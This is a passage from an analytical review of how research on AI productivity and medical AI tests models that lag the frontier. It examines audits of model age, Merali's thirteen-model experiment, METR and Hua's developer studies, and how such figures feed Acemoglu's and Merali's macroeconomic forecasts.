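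These omissions can hide an additional lag that the ECI gap doesn't include. Epoch AI calculates a model's ECI from its best result on each benchmark across settings. If researchers tested the model with its reasoning off, the system they tested was further behind than its ECI suggests.

Small handicaps can also add up. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this by multiplying the shares of performance that remain after each one. If nine settings each reduce performance by 10%, 0.9⁹, or about 39%, of the original performance remains. This treats the losses as independent, but in practice one feature can partly make up for the lack of another. When they applied the idea to a programming benchmark, they had direct measurements for only three of the nine steps, and each of those also involved a change of model. The example shows that the combined loss could be large but does not measure it.

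### Medical trials and the age of their models

Bin Tareaf and colleagues used PubMed, the main database of biomedical research, and detected model names by searching titles and abstracts for fixed patterns. The number of papers grew from 52 in the first quarter of 2023 to 2,346 in the second quarter of 2026. They could date a model in 5,775 of the papers. For each one, they calculated:

λ = q − max r_f(q)

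Here q is the quarter of publication, and r_f(q) is the quarter of the latest release in model family f available by then. If a paper names several families, the newest counts. The mean age λ rose from 1.33 to 6.08 quarters over the period, or from about 4 to 18 months.

Part of this rise is automatic, because a family with no new releases ages by one quarter every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that the mean age would have grown by 0.753 quarters per quarter if researchers had kept studying the same mix of families as in 2023. It actually grew by 0.329. Researchers therefore avoided about 56% of the ageing (1 − 0.329/0.753) by moving to newer models, but they moved too slowly to keep the mean age constant.

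The final figure of 6.08 is probably somewhat too high, because the list of release dates includes none from 2026. For instance, a paper published in spring 2026 that used GPT-5.5 counts as a test of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025.

The median randomised trial tested a model released seven quarters earlier, while the median preprint tested one released a single quarter earlier. After adjusting for publication date, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that randomised trials tested models 4.62 quarters older than ordinary empirical studies did. However, PubMed had only 84 randomised trials, and only 58 of them named a model that the audit could date. When the researchers compared averages instead of medians, the difference fell to 1.57 quarters and was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

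### Slow research or a choice of old models

Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that randomised trials are behind because of the models researchers choose, and that researchers could choose differently. They reject the usual explanation, that rigorous research takes so long that newer models come out in the meantime. They counted a model family as discontinued if its latest release came before 2024, and found that 62% of the randomised trials had tested such a family, compared with 16% of preprints. The 22 trials of families still under development used models no older than those in other studies (a difference of 0.02 quarters, with an interval of −0.50 to 0.55).

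If this is right, it is good news, since choosing a newer model is easier than speeding up a trial. But 22 trials is a small sample, and Bin Tareaf and colleagues say the result does not rule out an effect of time. More importantly, their measure would hide such an effect even in a much larger sample.

Two trials could start in spring 2023, come out in the third quarter of 2025, and use equally new models, yet the audit could assign them very different lags. Suppose one used GPT-4 and the other GPT-3.5 Turbo, both released in the first quarter of 2023. The audit treats a paper that names GPT-4 as having tested the latest GPT-4 model available at publication, which was GPT-4.1, released in the second quarter of 2025. It would therefore count the GPT-4 trial's model as one quarter old and the GPT-3.5 trial's as ten quarters old. It would also count the GPT-3.5 trial as having chosen a discontinued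 family.

Half of the 22 trials name GPT-4. Among model families still under development, the calculated age depends mostly on how recently the company released something and hardly at all on how long the study took, so "still under development" is a poor control for time. Whether a family counts as discontinued also depends partly on time, because the audit classifies families using releases up to the end of 2025. A team that began in 2023 could not have known which families would last.

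Vague model names also distort the results. The audit counts any paper that mentions only "ChatGPT" as a test of GPT-3.5, although ChatGPT has run on many newer models since. Its published search pattern for GPT-4 also appears to miss the spelling "ChatGPT-4", so a paper that used only that form would count as GPT-3.5 too. Only half of randomised trials gave a model version or similar detail in their title or abstract, compared with 83% of studies that compare several models, so trials are more likely to be counted as testing older models than they did. Gringras and Salahshoor had the same problem, and their median gap fell from 10.45 to 9.01 points when they assigned "ChatGPT" to whichever model was likely at the time.

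The 40 studies in Iacono's set fit both explanations. The newest model in each study had a median age of 395 days in the 25 journal articles and 56 days in the 14 preprints, a gap that slow publishing would produce. But publishing delays can't explain the three preprints from July 2026 that tested models more than 450 days old. One journal article described students' experience with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, about 758 days after that model's release. The researchers used the newer GPT-5 to polish the text but not to repeat any tests.

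Most of the lag in the field studies of work seems to have built up after they began. The experiments with support agents, with Copilot at Microsoft and with METR's first group of developers all started with new models or tools, so choosing a newer model at the start would have done little to reduce the lag.

Even a trial published quickly can lag behind the newest models. From June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial on whether AI models helped novices with laboratory work in biology. They found no significant difference in how many participants completed the whole series of tasks. They released the result in February 2026, about six months after the laboratory work ended, which is quick for a trial of this kind. By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so the mid-2025 models in the trial were already a generation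 old. The trial provided evidence about what novices could do with AI in the summer of 2025, but it could not show whether the newer models would have helped them more.

### Claims about AI in general

Testing an old model misleads readers less if they know which model it was, so Gringras and Salahshoor also checked how researchers worded the conclusions in their abstracts. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts (interval 47.3% to 57.9%) made a claim about AI in general. They illustrate the risk with an invented study that tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads only that sentence can't tell that a small model failed under restricted conditions.

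The language model that labelled the abstracts found about three-quarters of the general claims that human coders marked. It classed a little over 40% of the abstracts as generalising beyond the tested model, and Gringras and Salahshoor corrected this share using 231 papers with agreed human labels. The human coders also disagreed on some labels. The corrected share is 50.2% with one coder's labels as the standard and 58.6% with the other's. On any of these figures, about half of the abstracts generalise beyond the tested model.

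General claims are becoming more common. The share of hand-coded papers making one rose from 42% in 2022–2024 to 60% in 2025–2026. Across the whole set, the odds of a general claim rose by 23% with each year of publication. Over the same period, the tested models fell further behind the newest ones.

A team that tests a dozen leading models with full settings has some grounds for a conclusion about current AI, but the audit doesn't distinguish its claims from those of a team that tested a single weak model. Gringras and Salahshoor also counted a narrower group of papers that tested a model at least 12 points behind, left out information on settings, and made a general claim with no human performance for comparison. In fields where they expected a human comparison, 8.9% of papers met this definition, and 36.8% met a looser one that required either the general claim or the missing comparison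 instead of both.

### Whether pessimistic papers tested older models

If old models make AI look worse than it is, one might expect papers with negative conclusions to have tested models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones. Gringras and Salahshoor predicted this before their analysis and tested it on 12,660 papers, using a model that can be written as:

gap_i = β·Negative_i + field and year effects + journal effect + ε_i

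Negative_i is one if the paper's conclusion about AI was negative and zero if it was positive. Other conclusions have their own terms. The field and year effects account for some fields using older models and for the gap growing over time. β is the extra gap in negative papers compared with positive ones.

The prediction failed. The estimated β was −0.29 ECI points (interval −0.79 to +0.20), so negative papers had, if anything, tested models slightly closer to the frontier. Even the top of the interval amounts to less than a week of progress. A simpler analysis without the journal effect gave −0.77, with an interval that excludes zero.

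Errors in the data could have hidden some of the difference. The language model coded each conclusion from the abstract, and its agreement with human coders fell just short of the standard that Gringras and Salahshoor had set in advance. Random errors in this coding would pull the estimate towards zero, but they would have to be very large to hide a difference of several points. Gringras and Salahshoor also left out two planned controls, the type of institution and the type of venue, because they lacked the data.

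Negative and positive papers lagged the newest models by similar amounts, which counts against the idea that sceptical researchers reach their conclusions by testing unusually old models. The lag could still make the literature as a whole too pessimistic, because newer models could affect the two kinds of conclusion differently. If a model passed an exam in 2024, newer models probably pass it too, so the positive conclusion still holds. If a model failed, newer ones may pass, and the negative conclusion would no longer hold.

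Testing whether newer models would change the negative findings would require rerunning those studies, which Gringras and Salahshoor did not do. They state that a finding isn't necessarily wrong because it comes from an older model, and that their data can't show whether any particular conclusion would change.

### Checklists, dated claims and reruns

The audits' proposed remedies mostly aim to make the lag visible, which is easier than removing it. Gringras and Salahshoor wrote a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI for papers that test language models. Its three core items are the exact model version, whether the claim is about the strongest models or a cheaper kind, and whether any reasoning mode was on. They estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences, and propose that editors reject papers that omit them.

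The checklist includes the test date, but not among its core items, even though missing dates cause most of the uncertainty about the size of the gap. A separate specification of the same checklist requires both the date and the model version for acceptance. Gringras and Salahshoor have not yet reconciled the two documents. The specification's rule is more useful for readers who want to know how old a result is.

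It is uncertain whether more checklists would change much. CONSORT-AI, a guideline for reporting clinical trials of AI, already calls for identifying the version of the algorithm. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found such details in only half of the trials, but they searched only titles and abstracts, and the full papers may include more. In an earlier audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, which Gringras and Salahshoor cite, 96.9% named the model version but only 50.9% gave the date of the queries.

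Iacono recommends that authors present their results as dated observations and state the settings they used. When a journal accepts the paper, they would add a short note listing the models released since the tests and the conclusions those models might affect. This takes little effort and requires no new experiment.

One proposal is to partially rerun studies whose conclusions are both important and likely to change. Researchers would choose a small set of cases in advance, such as borderline ones or serious failures, and test a successor model on them. They would publish the results as a dated supplement and leave the original analysis unchanged. The proposal is untested, and nobody has yet shown that a small rerun predicts the result of a full one.

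Three teams in Iacono's set clearly reran their tests on newer models, and their work shows what is feasible. One tested in 2023 and 2024 how well ChatGPT-3.5 followed treatment guidelines for a severe type of epileptic seizure, then added GPT-4o and GPT-5 in August 2025, shortly before publication. Another compared successive OpenAI models, up to GPT-5, on medical cases and exam-style questions. The third added models as little as 22 days old to a programming benchmark, but also changed how it built the benchmark, so its old and new scores are not strictly comparable.

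Bin Tareaf and colleagues propose that trials either specify the newest model available when researchers register their plan or let researchers replace the model during the study. Replacing it would keep the trial more current, but the result would average the effects of several models unless researchers analysed each period separately, which requires more participants.

These remedies suit tests of models much better than experiments on workers. A team can put the same exam questions to a new model in an afternoon. Repeating a productivity experiment means recruiting people again, which METR's second trial showed is hard once programmers refuse to work without AI. A partial rerun on an old experiment's tasks could show that a newer model completes more of them by itself, but not how much time it saves its users, which also depends on how they check its work and what they do while it runs.

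## An experiment that compared thirteen models

Measuring how much more a newer model helps its users requires giving comparable people older and newer models for the same work. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale University, reported an experiment of this kind with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025). Merali estimated that people needed about 8% less time for a task for each year newer their model was.

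The 8% figure does not cleanly measure the difference between an old model and a new one, because Merali's calculation includes people who had no AI at all. It could still be a starting point for correcting an old study for its lag.

### Nine tasks for three professions

Merali recruited most of the participants through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. They had to earn more than $40,000 a year, have at least a year's experience in their profession and pass a screening survey that about 90% of applicants failed. Nearly half had worked in their field for five years or more.

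Each profession had three tasks, which took about 26 minutes on average. Data analysts might use test results to choose one of four checkout pages for an online grocer, consultants might plan a skincare brand's response to a viral video about one of its creams, and managers might choose a steel supplier for a $50 million construction bid. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if an experienced member of their profession rated it at least 5 out of 7.

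Merali randomly assigned participants to one of 13 models or to no AI. The models ranged from Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, to OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. Those given a model had a practice session with it, then used it through a website that recorded what they did. The paper came out on 24 December 2025, when its newest model was between four and five months old.

In this experiment, people using older and newer models did the same tasks under the same rules. Studies done a year apart are harder to compare because workers, tools and habits also change in that time.

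### How much any AI helped

Merali first compared everyone who had a model with everyone who had none. He reports that AI raised base earnings by 81%, from $0.69 to $1.24 a minute, and grades by 0.6 points out of 7.

The 81% gain is too high for the average participant. Its $0.69 baseline is the constant in a regression that adjusts for profession and task, so it describes one reference group, not everyone without AI. The unadjusted averages are $0.98 without AI and $1.47 with it, a gain of 50%.

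Average time fell much less, from 26.7 to 25.0 minutes. That is a drop of 6%, or about 9% after the adjustment, and either could easily be due to chance. Earnings per minute can rise a lot while average time barely falls, because very quick finishers greatly raise the average earnings per minute. Someone who earns $15 in five minutes makes $3 a minute, while someone who takes 40 minutes makes 38 cents a minute. AI may have let some participants finish very quickly while barely speeding up the rest.

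### Where the 8% comes from

For the effect of newer models, Merali estimated an equation that can be written as:

log T_i = α + β·M_i + task effects + ε_i

T_i is the time participant i took, and M_i is the number of months between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the release of the participant's model. The task effects account for some tasks taking longer than others. The estimate of β is −0.0069 a month. Since e^(12 × −0.0069) is about 0.92, a model released a year later is associated with about 8% less time, or about two minutes on a 25-minute task.

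The p-value is about 0.04, so if release date made no difference, chance would produce a slope at least this steep about 4% of the time. The standard error of 0.0033 gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 15% a year.

The true uncertainty is probably larger. The calculation treats every submission as separate evidence about release dates, but there were only 13 models, with roughly 24 submissions each. A model can be unusually good or bad for its age, for instance because it is a small, cheap version. With so few models, one or two unusual ones can change the slope of the line.

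### People without AI counted as month zero

Merali gave participants without AI, who made about a third of the submissions, the value M = 0, as if they had used a model released in November 2022. The slope therefore combines the difference between using AI and not using it with the difference between newer and older models.

The invented example below has three groups of equal size. The minutes are typical times for a task.

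| Group | Value of M | Minutes, case A | Minutes, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Model released November 2023 | 12 | 25 | 30 |
| Model released November 2024 | 24 | 25 | 25 |
| Slope from the regression | | 8.7% less per year | 8.7% less per year |
| Actual gain from the newer model | | none | 17% less |

The regression gives the same answer in case A, where any AI helps and the newer model adds nothing, as in case B, where only the newer model helps. The 8% could therefore be too high or too low as a measure of what a year of progress adds for someone who already uses AI.

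If the models' release dates were spread evenly from July 2023 to August 2025, about three-quarters of the weight in Merali's slope would come from the gap between people with and without AI, and only about a quarter from differences among the models. The simplest check would be to repeat the regression by release date on AI users alone, which Merali does not report.

Merali's results on quality suggest the problem is real. On tasks that needed no outside tools, grades rose by 0.38 points for each year later that a model was released when he included the group without AI. Access to any model raised grades on these tasks by 0.82 points. With evenly spread release dates, that increase alone would produce a slope of about 0.36 points a year, even if every model helped equally. When he looked only at AI users and compared models by size, the improvement disappeared.

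The nearest available check on time uses training compute, the amount of calculation that went into building a model. Among AI users, ten times more compute was associated with about 6% less time, but the interval runs from 16% less to 6% more. Data analysts and managers were somewhat faster with models trained on more compute, and consultants were somewhat slower, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

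Merali's registration of May 2025 lists productivity by training compute as the main analysis, for 250 people in five professions using 16 models. The published experiment covered three professions, 13 models and twice as many people, and the abstract leads with the result by release date. Such changes are common, and a larger sample is an improvement, but the planned analysis gave a result that chance could explain, while the analysis by release date gave a significant one. The paper also cites the registration number of Merali's earlier experiment with translators instead of the number for this one.

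### Computing power and algorithms

Merali attributes 56% of the yearly gain to greater training compute and 44% to algorithmic progress, meaning better model designs, data and training methods. He obtained the split by subtraction:

1. The regression on release date gives a total gain of 8.3% a year.
2. Training compute grew about sixfold a year among the models, and ten times more compute goes with 6% less time, so compute contributes about 4.8% a year.
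3. The remaining 3.5% is algorithmic progress.

These figures actually give 58% and 42%, the shares in the paper's discussion section.

Subtracting the compute estimate from the total to find the share for algorithms has two weaknesses. The total includes the people without AI, counted as month zero, but the compute estimate leaves them out, so any distortion from counting them this way ends up in the share for algorithms. Newer models also tend to be larger, so a regression on compute alone counts some of the gains from better methods as gains from compute. A single regression with both measures would help separate the two effects. Merali announces one, but his results do not include it.

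Training compute also excludes the computation a model does while answering, which became important with reasoning models. The interval for compute includes zero, so the data are compatible with compute explaining none of the gain or all of it. Merali acknowledges that the exact split is uncertain. The split doesn't matter when correcting an old study for its lag, because a user who switches to a newer model gets both kinds of progress at once.

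### Tasks that needed tools

Four of the nine tasks were "agentic", here meaning that they required several steps in outside software or documents. In one, a manager had to correct a junior analyst's report against two long International Monetary Fund publications. Another required making a Gantt chart, a bar chart of a project's schedule, in a spreadsheet.

AI helped much less with agentic tasks. It raised earnings, including bonuses, by $0.34 a minute on these tasks, which was not statistically significant, and by $1.58 a minute on the others. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large.

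Merali also reports that model progress reduced the time spent on agentic tasks by 4.8% a year, compared with 10.7% on other tasks. But his tables show that both figures were about 10% after he adjusted for participants' background, ability and familiarity with AI. There is fairly good evidence that chatbots helped less with agentic tasks, but only weak evidence that model progress brought smaller gains on them.

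How participants accessed the models matters more than either estimate. They used a text chat window, so they had to move information between the chatbot and their documents by hand. Merali warns that this may understate what AI could do, particularly on agentic tasks. By 2025, several companies sold agents that could work in files directly, and programmers gained far more output from coding agents than from code completion. The experiment left out this kind of progress because it gave every model the same chat window, so the 8% estimate covers only better models in an unchanged tool.

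### An earlier experiment with translators

Merali (2024, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*) had already tried the method on 300 professional translators working from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic. Each first translated a text without help, to measure their skill, and then did five more short translations with one of 13 models or with none. Three professional translators graded each translation, and a high average grade earned a bonus.

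Access to any model cut the average time by 31%, from ten minutes to just under seven. Merali estimated that a tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by a further 12.3%. That figure comes from a regression that measures time in seconds. A regression that uses the logarithm of time, which is closer to the later experiment's method, gives about 9%.

| | Translators, 2024 | Consultants, analysts and managers, 2025 |
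|---|---|---|
| Change in average time with any model | −31% | −6% (not significant) |
| Change in time with ten times more compute | −9% | −6% (not significant) |
| Change in grade with ten times more compute, out of 7 | +0.25 | −0.03 (not significant; tasks without tools) |
| Submissions by AI users | 1,392 | 316 |

The translation experiment is better evidence that stronger models save their users time, because its regressions leave out people who worked without AI. Its standard errors are probably too small, since five translations by one person are not independent and Merali mentions no adjustment for this. The models also spanned little more than a hundredfold range of compute.

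Ten times more compute cut the time taken by 21.1% for translators who had been slower than the median on the first text and by 4.9% for those who had been faster. Beginners also gained the most among support agents given a GPT-3 assistant. In this experiment, weaker workers gained more from improvements in the model itself, which suggests that a lag hides more of the possible gain for them than for stronger workers.

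Translation may be an unusually favourable case, because a model can do the whole job in one step and a translator can judge the draft by reading it. A plan for a company in crisis cannot be checked as quickly.

### Better answers that people did not pass on

In the 2025 experiment, Merali gave the five tasks that needed no tools directly to 11 of the models and had the answers graded for quality by the same standard as the participants' work. The models' grades rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. The best models scored above 6 out of 7, while people without AI averaged 3.5.

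People who used these models averaged about 4.3 regardless of which one they had. Participants with a weak model, which scored between 3.3 and 3.7 by itself, improved on its draft, but those with a model that would have scored 5 or 6 by itself handed in worse work than the model could have written.

The estimate for assisted work is fairly precise. Its interval for ten times more compute runs from a loss of 0.33 points to a gain of 0.27, which rules out a gain as large as the one the models made by themselves. The figures for the models alone come from only 109 graded answers, about ten per model, so the scores of individual models are rough.

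Participants lowered the quality of strong models' answers even though pasting them in unchanged would often have doubled their pay. Merali suggests that people can improve only on work slightly better than their own, and pull much better work down towards their own level. He also suggests that they stop once the work seems good enough. Participants may have asked for help with parts of a task, whereas Merali gave the model the full instructions. Merali refused to pay for work that showed signs of bot use, and if participants knew this, some may have rewritten good answers to look like their own. The experiment did not test any of these explanations.

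*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) offers a mathematical model of a related mechanism, in which users misjudge how much scaling has improved an AI system and so misallocate their own effort. As a result, the joint result may not improve even when the AI does.

The quality of assisted work can rise with larger models, as the translators' grades did. But its flatness in this experiment shows that a lag can distort different kinds of study by very different amounts. At the sixfold yearly growth in compute that Merali assumes, the models' own grades would rise by about 0.4 points a year. A two-year-old test of a model working alone would then give a grade about 0.8 points too low, a gap as large as the gain a person got from having any AI at all. The same two-year lag would have made almost no difference to the measured quality of assisted work.

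Other tests of models working alone also show steady improvement. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) tested models on work tasks from 44 occupations and found that the best models improved roughly linearly over time. Relying on old studies is therefore worse for a company that plans to let a model do a job by itself than for one that plans to give its staff a chatbot.

### Correcting an old study for its lag

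Taken at face value, the 8% gives a simple correction for the time people need with AI:

time with a current model = time in the old study × 0.92^L

L is the lag in years. For a two-year lag, 0.92² is 0.85, so a task done with AI would take 85% of the time implied by the old study. Suppose the study found that a job takes 100 minutes by hand and 80 with AI. The corrected time with AI is 68 minutes, and the saving grows from 20% to 32%.

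With the interval of 0.5% to 15% a year, the 68 minutes could be anywhere from 58 to 79. The correction is also an extrapolation for tools outside the range that Merali tested. The support agents' GPT-3 assistant was older than any of his models, and its supplier had trained it for one job. A model from 2026 may not continue the trend, because the frontier on Epoch AI's index has risen faster since reasoning models arrived. A single yearly rate also gives the same correction for a year of slow progress as for a year of fast progress. Merali nonetheless extends the 8% rate over ten years to project US productivity.

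METR's two trials with open-source developers suggest a much faster change. In the first trial, work that took 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. In the second, it took 82 minutes with AI for the developers who returned. The time with AI thus fell 31% in about a year or less, whereas at the 8% rate it would have fallen only to about 110 minutes.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. If METR's estimates are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the fall is 5% to 50%, which includes 8%. There are also good reasons to expect the true figures to differ. Many of METR's developers had moved from an AI code editor to coding agents, while Merali's participants all used the same chat window. METR's developers had also had months to learn the tools and worked on projects they knew well. The second trial lost some of the developers and tasks that would have gained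 most, so the real change may have been larger than 31%.

METR's pilot with a single fixed task also found a much larger gain than 8% a year would suggest. People with Claude Fable 5 reached the same result in 45% less time than people with Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older.

### When developers lost their best model

Yining Hua of Harvard University found no clear gain from newer models in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026). On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive forced the company to withdraw it for 19 days. Most of the model's users on GitHub moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 10.8 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming problems. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

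Hua estimated that the share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. In Hua's comparison of six upgrades to newer Claude models in 2026, developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%.

The merge rate could rise very little because developers were already merging more than nine in ten pull requests. In a sample Hua examined, developers had merged their own work in 95% of the accepted pull requests, so a merge mostly showed that a developer considered the work finished. Developers used Fable 5 for only 27% of their pull requests after it returned. Hua also did not measure how long the work took.

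Hua's result is compatible with Merali's, although Hua presents it as different. Most of the upgrades came about two months apart. If a year of progress cuts the time on a task by 8%, two months would cut it by 1.4%. Hua's study cannot detect an effect that small, because its interval for weekly output spans 15 points.

Hua's explanation may also account for the difference from METR's pilot. Developers mostly give agents clear, simple jobs that the older model could already do, so a stronger model makes little difference. METR's participants were trying to make a program run as fast as possible, where a better model can always find more to improve. If this is right, an old study is out of date mainly for tasks that were too hard for the model it tested.

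### A panel for every new model

Merali is building ECONbench, a standing panel of consultants, data analysts, lawyers and financial analysts who will do standard tasks whenever a company releases a major model. The panel is meant to track productivity in near real time, so that results do not go out of date before publication. Merali does not seem to have published any ECONbench results yet. Coefficient Giving, which funded the 2025 experiment, is also funding ECONbench. Merali also plans similar experiments on machine-learning research tasks that take several days.

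A standing panel would remove much of the delay in recruiting people, and fixed tasks would make successive models easier to compare. But people who return for every release get better at the tasks and at using AI, so their improvement could be mistaken for progress in the models. Merali could separate the two effects by randomly giving some of the panel the previous model at each release, as METR's pilot did, and by reporting the difference between the two models separately from the difference between AI and no AI.

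## How old estimates enter economic forecasts

Governments and investors want forecasts of what AI will add to economic growth before anything like Merali's standing panel can report. Economists often make them by scaling up an estimate of how much AI saves on a single task to the whole economy. A ten-year forecast can then depend on a result from an old model, and someone who reads only the forecast won't see the experiment or its date.

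MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known forecast of this kind. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimated that AI would raise US productivity by less than 1% over ten years. He had circulated a draft of the paper in April 2024.

### Acemoglu's four numbers

Acemoglu uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which links savings on particular tasks to the productivity of the whole economy. If a task makes up 5% of the economy and its cost falls by 10%, overall productivity rises by about 0.5% (5% × 10%). For AI, the ten-year gain is:

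gain = E × P × S × L

E is the share of the economy's tasks "exposed" to AI, meaning AI could do most of the work. P is the share of exposed tasks that firms could profitably hand to AI within ten years. S is the saving in labour cost on those tasks, and L is labour's share of the total cost of those tasks.

The exposure figure comes from *GPTs are GPTs*, in which Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) judged how much of each occupational task a language model could do. The profitable share comes from *Beyond AI Exposure*, a study by Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) of computer vision, which is AI that interprets images. The saving is the average result of two early experiments, the study of support agents with a GPT-3 assistant and a writing experiment by Noy and Zhang.

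| Input | Value | AI behind the number |
|---|---|---|
| E, tasks exposed | 19.9% | Language models of early 2023 |
| P, share of those that are profitable | 23% | Computer vision |
| S, saving in labour cost | 27% | GPT-3 and the first ChatGPT |
| L, labour's share of cost | 57% | None |

E times P is 4.6% of the economy, and S times L is a 15.4% cost saving on that part, so the total gain is about 0.7%. Acemoglu's published estimate is no more than 0.66%. He then reduces it to less than 0.53%, because the early experiments covered tasks that AI learns easily and he expects smaller gains on harder ones.

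The GPT-3 chats were almost three years old when the draft circulated, and GPT-4 had been available for more than a year. A ten-year forecast also lengthens the lag, because it applies the 27% estimate to tools that firms will use in 2034. All of the inputs predate reasoning models and coding agents.

### Noy and Zhang's writing experiment

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals short writing jobs typical of their occupations, such as press releases, brief reports and delicate emails. A random half could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Experienced people in the same occupations graded the results.

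Participants with ChatGPT took 40% less time and received 18% higher grades. The gap between stronger and weaker writers narrowed, much as it did among support agents. The lag at testing was close to zero, since ChatGPT was only a few months old and GPT-4 was not yet out.

Acemoglu's 27% is the midpoint between this 40% and the 14% in the first version of the support-agent study. The 40% is a cut in time, while the 14% is a rise in output per hour, equivalent to a cut in time of about 12%. Treating both as cuts in time gives an average of 26%, so mixing the two measures hardly matters here, though it matters much more when the numbers are larger.

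An average of two studies also depends heavily on which studies are chosen. Adding METR's first trial, which found a 19% slowdown, would lower the average to about 12%. Noy and Zhang's tasks needed no knowledge of a particular company, and ChatGPT could write a complete draft, so their 40% result may be too high for much office work even though the model was old.

### Merali's recalculation

Merali used his experiment with thirteen models to redo Acemoglu's forecast, and the ten-year gain rose to about 20%. He kept the 19.9% exposure and the 57% labour share but changed the rest:

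1. He replaced the 27% saving with the 81.3% rise in earnings per minute among participants who had AI.
2. He assumed that each further year of model progress would cut the time for a task by 8%, and took the fifth year as typical of the decade. Output per hour then becomes 1.813 / 0.92⁵ = 2.751 times what it is without AI, a rise of 175%.
3. He dropped the 23% profitable share, arguing that running a model costs almost nothing compared with a professional's wages.

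The result is 0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 19.9%.

However, Acemoglu's formula requires a cost saving, and Merali entered an increase in output. Producing 175% more per hour means each unit takes 64% less time, so the saving is 64%. Exposure times labour's share is 0.113, so the formula can't give more than 11.3%, even if AI did all the exposed work for free, which would be a 100% saving.

The table changes one step at a time to show where the increase comes from.

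| Calculation | Ten-year gain |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs, with a 27% saving | 0.7% |
| Saving from Merali's experiment (81% more per minute, or 45% less cost) | 1.2% |
| Five more years of progress at 8% a year (64% less cost) | 1.7% |
| Firms use AI on all exposed tasks instead of 23% of them | 7.2% |
| The 175% rise in output replaces the 64% saving | 19.9% |

Using the newer experiment multiplies the forecast by about 1.7, and assuming future progress multiplies it by another 1.4. Dropping the profitability step multiplies it by 4.3, and using the rise in output multiplies it by 2.8. These last two changes, which are unrelated to the age of the models, therefore account for most of the gap between the two forecasts.

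Merali's last step is partly defensible. Hulten's theorem is exact only for small changes, and for large ones the gain depends on what the extra output is worth. Merali's 20% would be right if workers spent as long on the exposed tasks as before and each additional report or analysis were worth as much as the earlier ones. If buyers instead kept spending the same share of their income on this work, so that prices fell as output grew, the gain would be about 12% (2.751^0.113 = 1.12). Both figures assume that firms use AI on every exposed task.

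Merali did not use a still larger figure, a 146% rise in earnings including bonuses, but the 81% is also too high for the average participant. Replacing it with the unadjusted rise of 50% lowers the 20% estimate to about 14.5%. Time per task, which is closer to what an employer pays for, fell by 6% to 9%. Using that range in Acemoglu's original formula gives a ten-year gain of only about 0.2%.

### The effect of the lag alone

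Another way to isolate the lag is to update only the 27% and keep Acemoglu's other inputs. ChatGPT was almost four years old in October 2026. If task times fell 8% a year, work that took 73% of the original time with early ChatGPT would now take about 52%, a saving of 48%. The forecast would rise from 0.7% to 1.2%. The interval around the 8% allows anything from 0.7% to 1.6%. Even a saving of 100% would raise the forecast only to 2.6%, because E and P limit it to work that makes up 4.6% of the economy.

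An outdated saving therefore makes Acemoglu's forecast too low by about half a percentage point, if the 8% can be trusted. Better models also change the other inputs. A coding agent can take over tasks that a 2023 chatbot could only help with, which raises the exposed share. The 23% is probably too low for language models, because a computer-vision system often has to be built for a particular job, whereas a firm can buy a chatbot subscription for a whole office. Merali's 100% is too high, because privacy rules and closed systems keep chatbots out of much office work. With a 64% saving, raising this input from 23% to 100% would raise the gain from 1.7% to 7.2%, so better evidence on what firms can profitably automate would improve the forecast more than another experiment on time saved.

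Workers' reports in the European Central Bank's survey imply that AI saved about 3.8% of all working hours in 2026. If the savings were real and workers turned all of them into extra output, output per hour would already be about 4% higher. Acemoglu's formula counts only labour's 57% share of cost, so on his measure the gain would be about 2.2% (3.8% × 0.57), roughly three times the 0.7% he forecast for the United States over a decade. Both assumptions are uncertain, because workers in METR's first trial misjudged their own speed and nine in ten executives in the four-country survey had seen no effect on productivity.

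### An average of 45 studies

Acemoglu had few estimates to choose from in early 2024. A year later, *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) pooled many more in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies. It covered 45 studies of people using generative AI for real work tasks. Coupé and Wu could express the results of 41 as percentage changes, which gave them 1,161 estimates.

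Their preferred average is a gain of 16.7%, below Acemoglu's 27%. Using it in his formula, as a cost saving of 14%, lowers the forecast ten-year gain to about 0.4%. An early estimate can therefore be too high as well as too low, and using more evidence lowers this forecast by about the same proportion as the lag correction raises it.

The gains reported in abstracts were much higher, averaging 33% across the 20 studies that gave a percentage there. A forecaster who collects numbers from abstracts will get a larger effect than one who uses every estimate in the same papers.

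One reason an average can be too high is publication bias, which arises when researchers are more likely to publish large or statistically significant effects. Small, imprecise studies then show bigger gains than large ones, because only their lucky results come out. Coupé and Wu checked for this by relating each estimate to its standard error:

estimate_i = b₀ + b₁·SE_i + error_i

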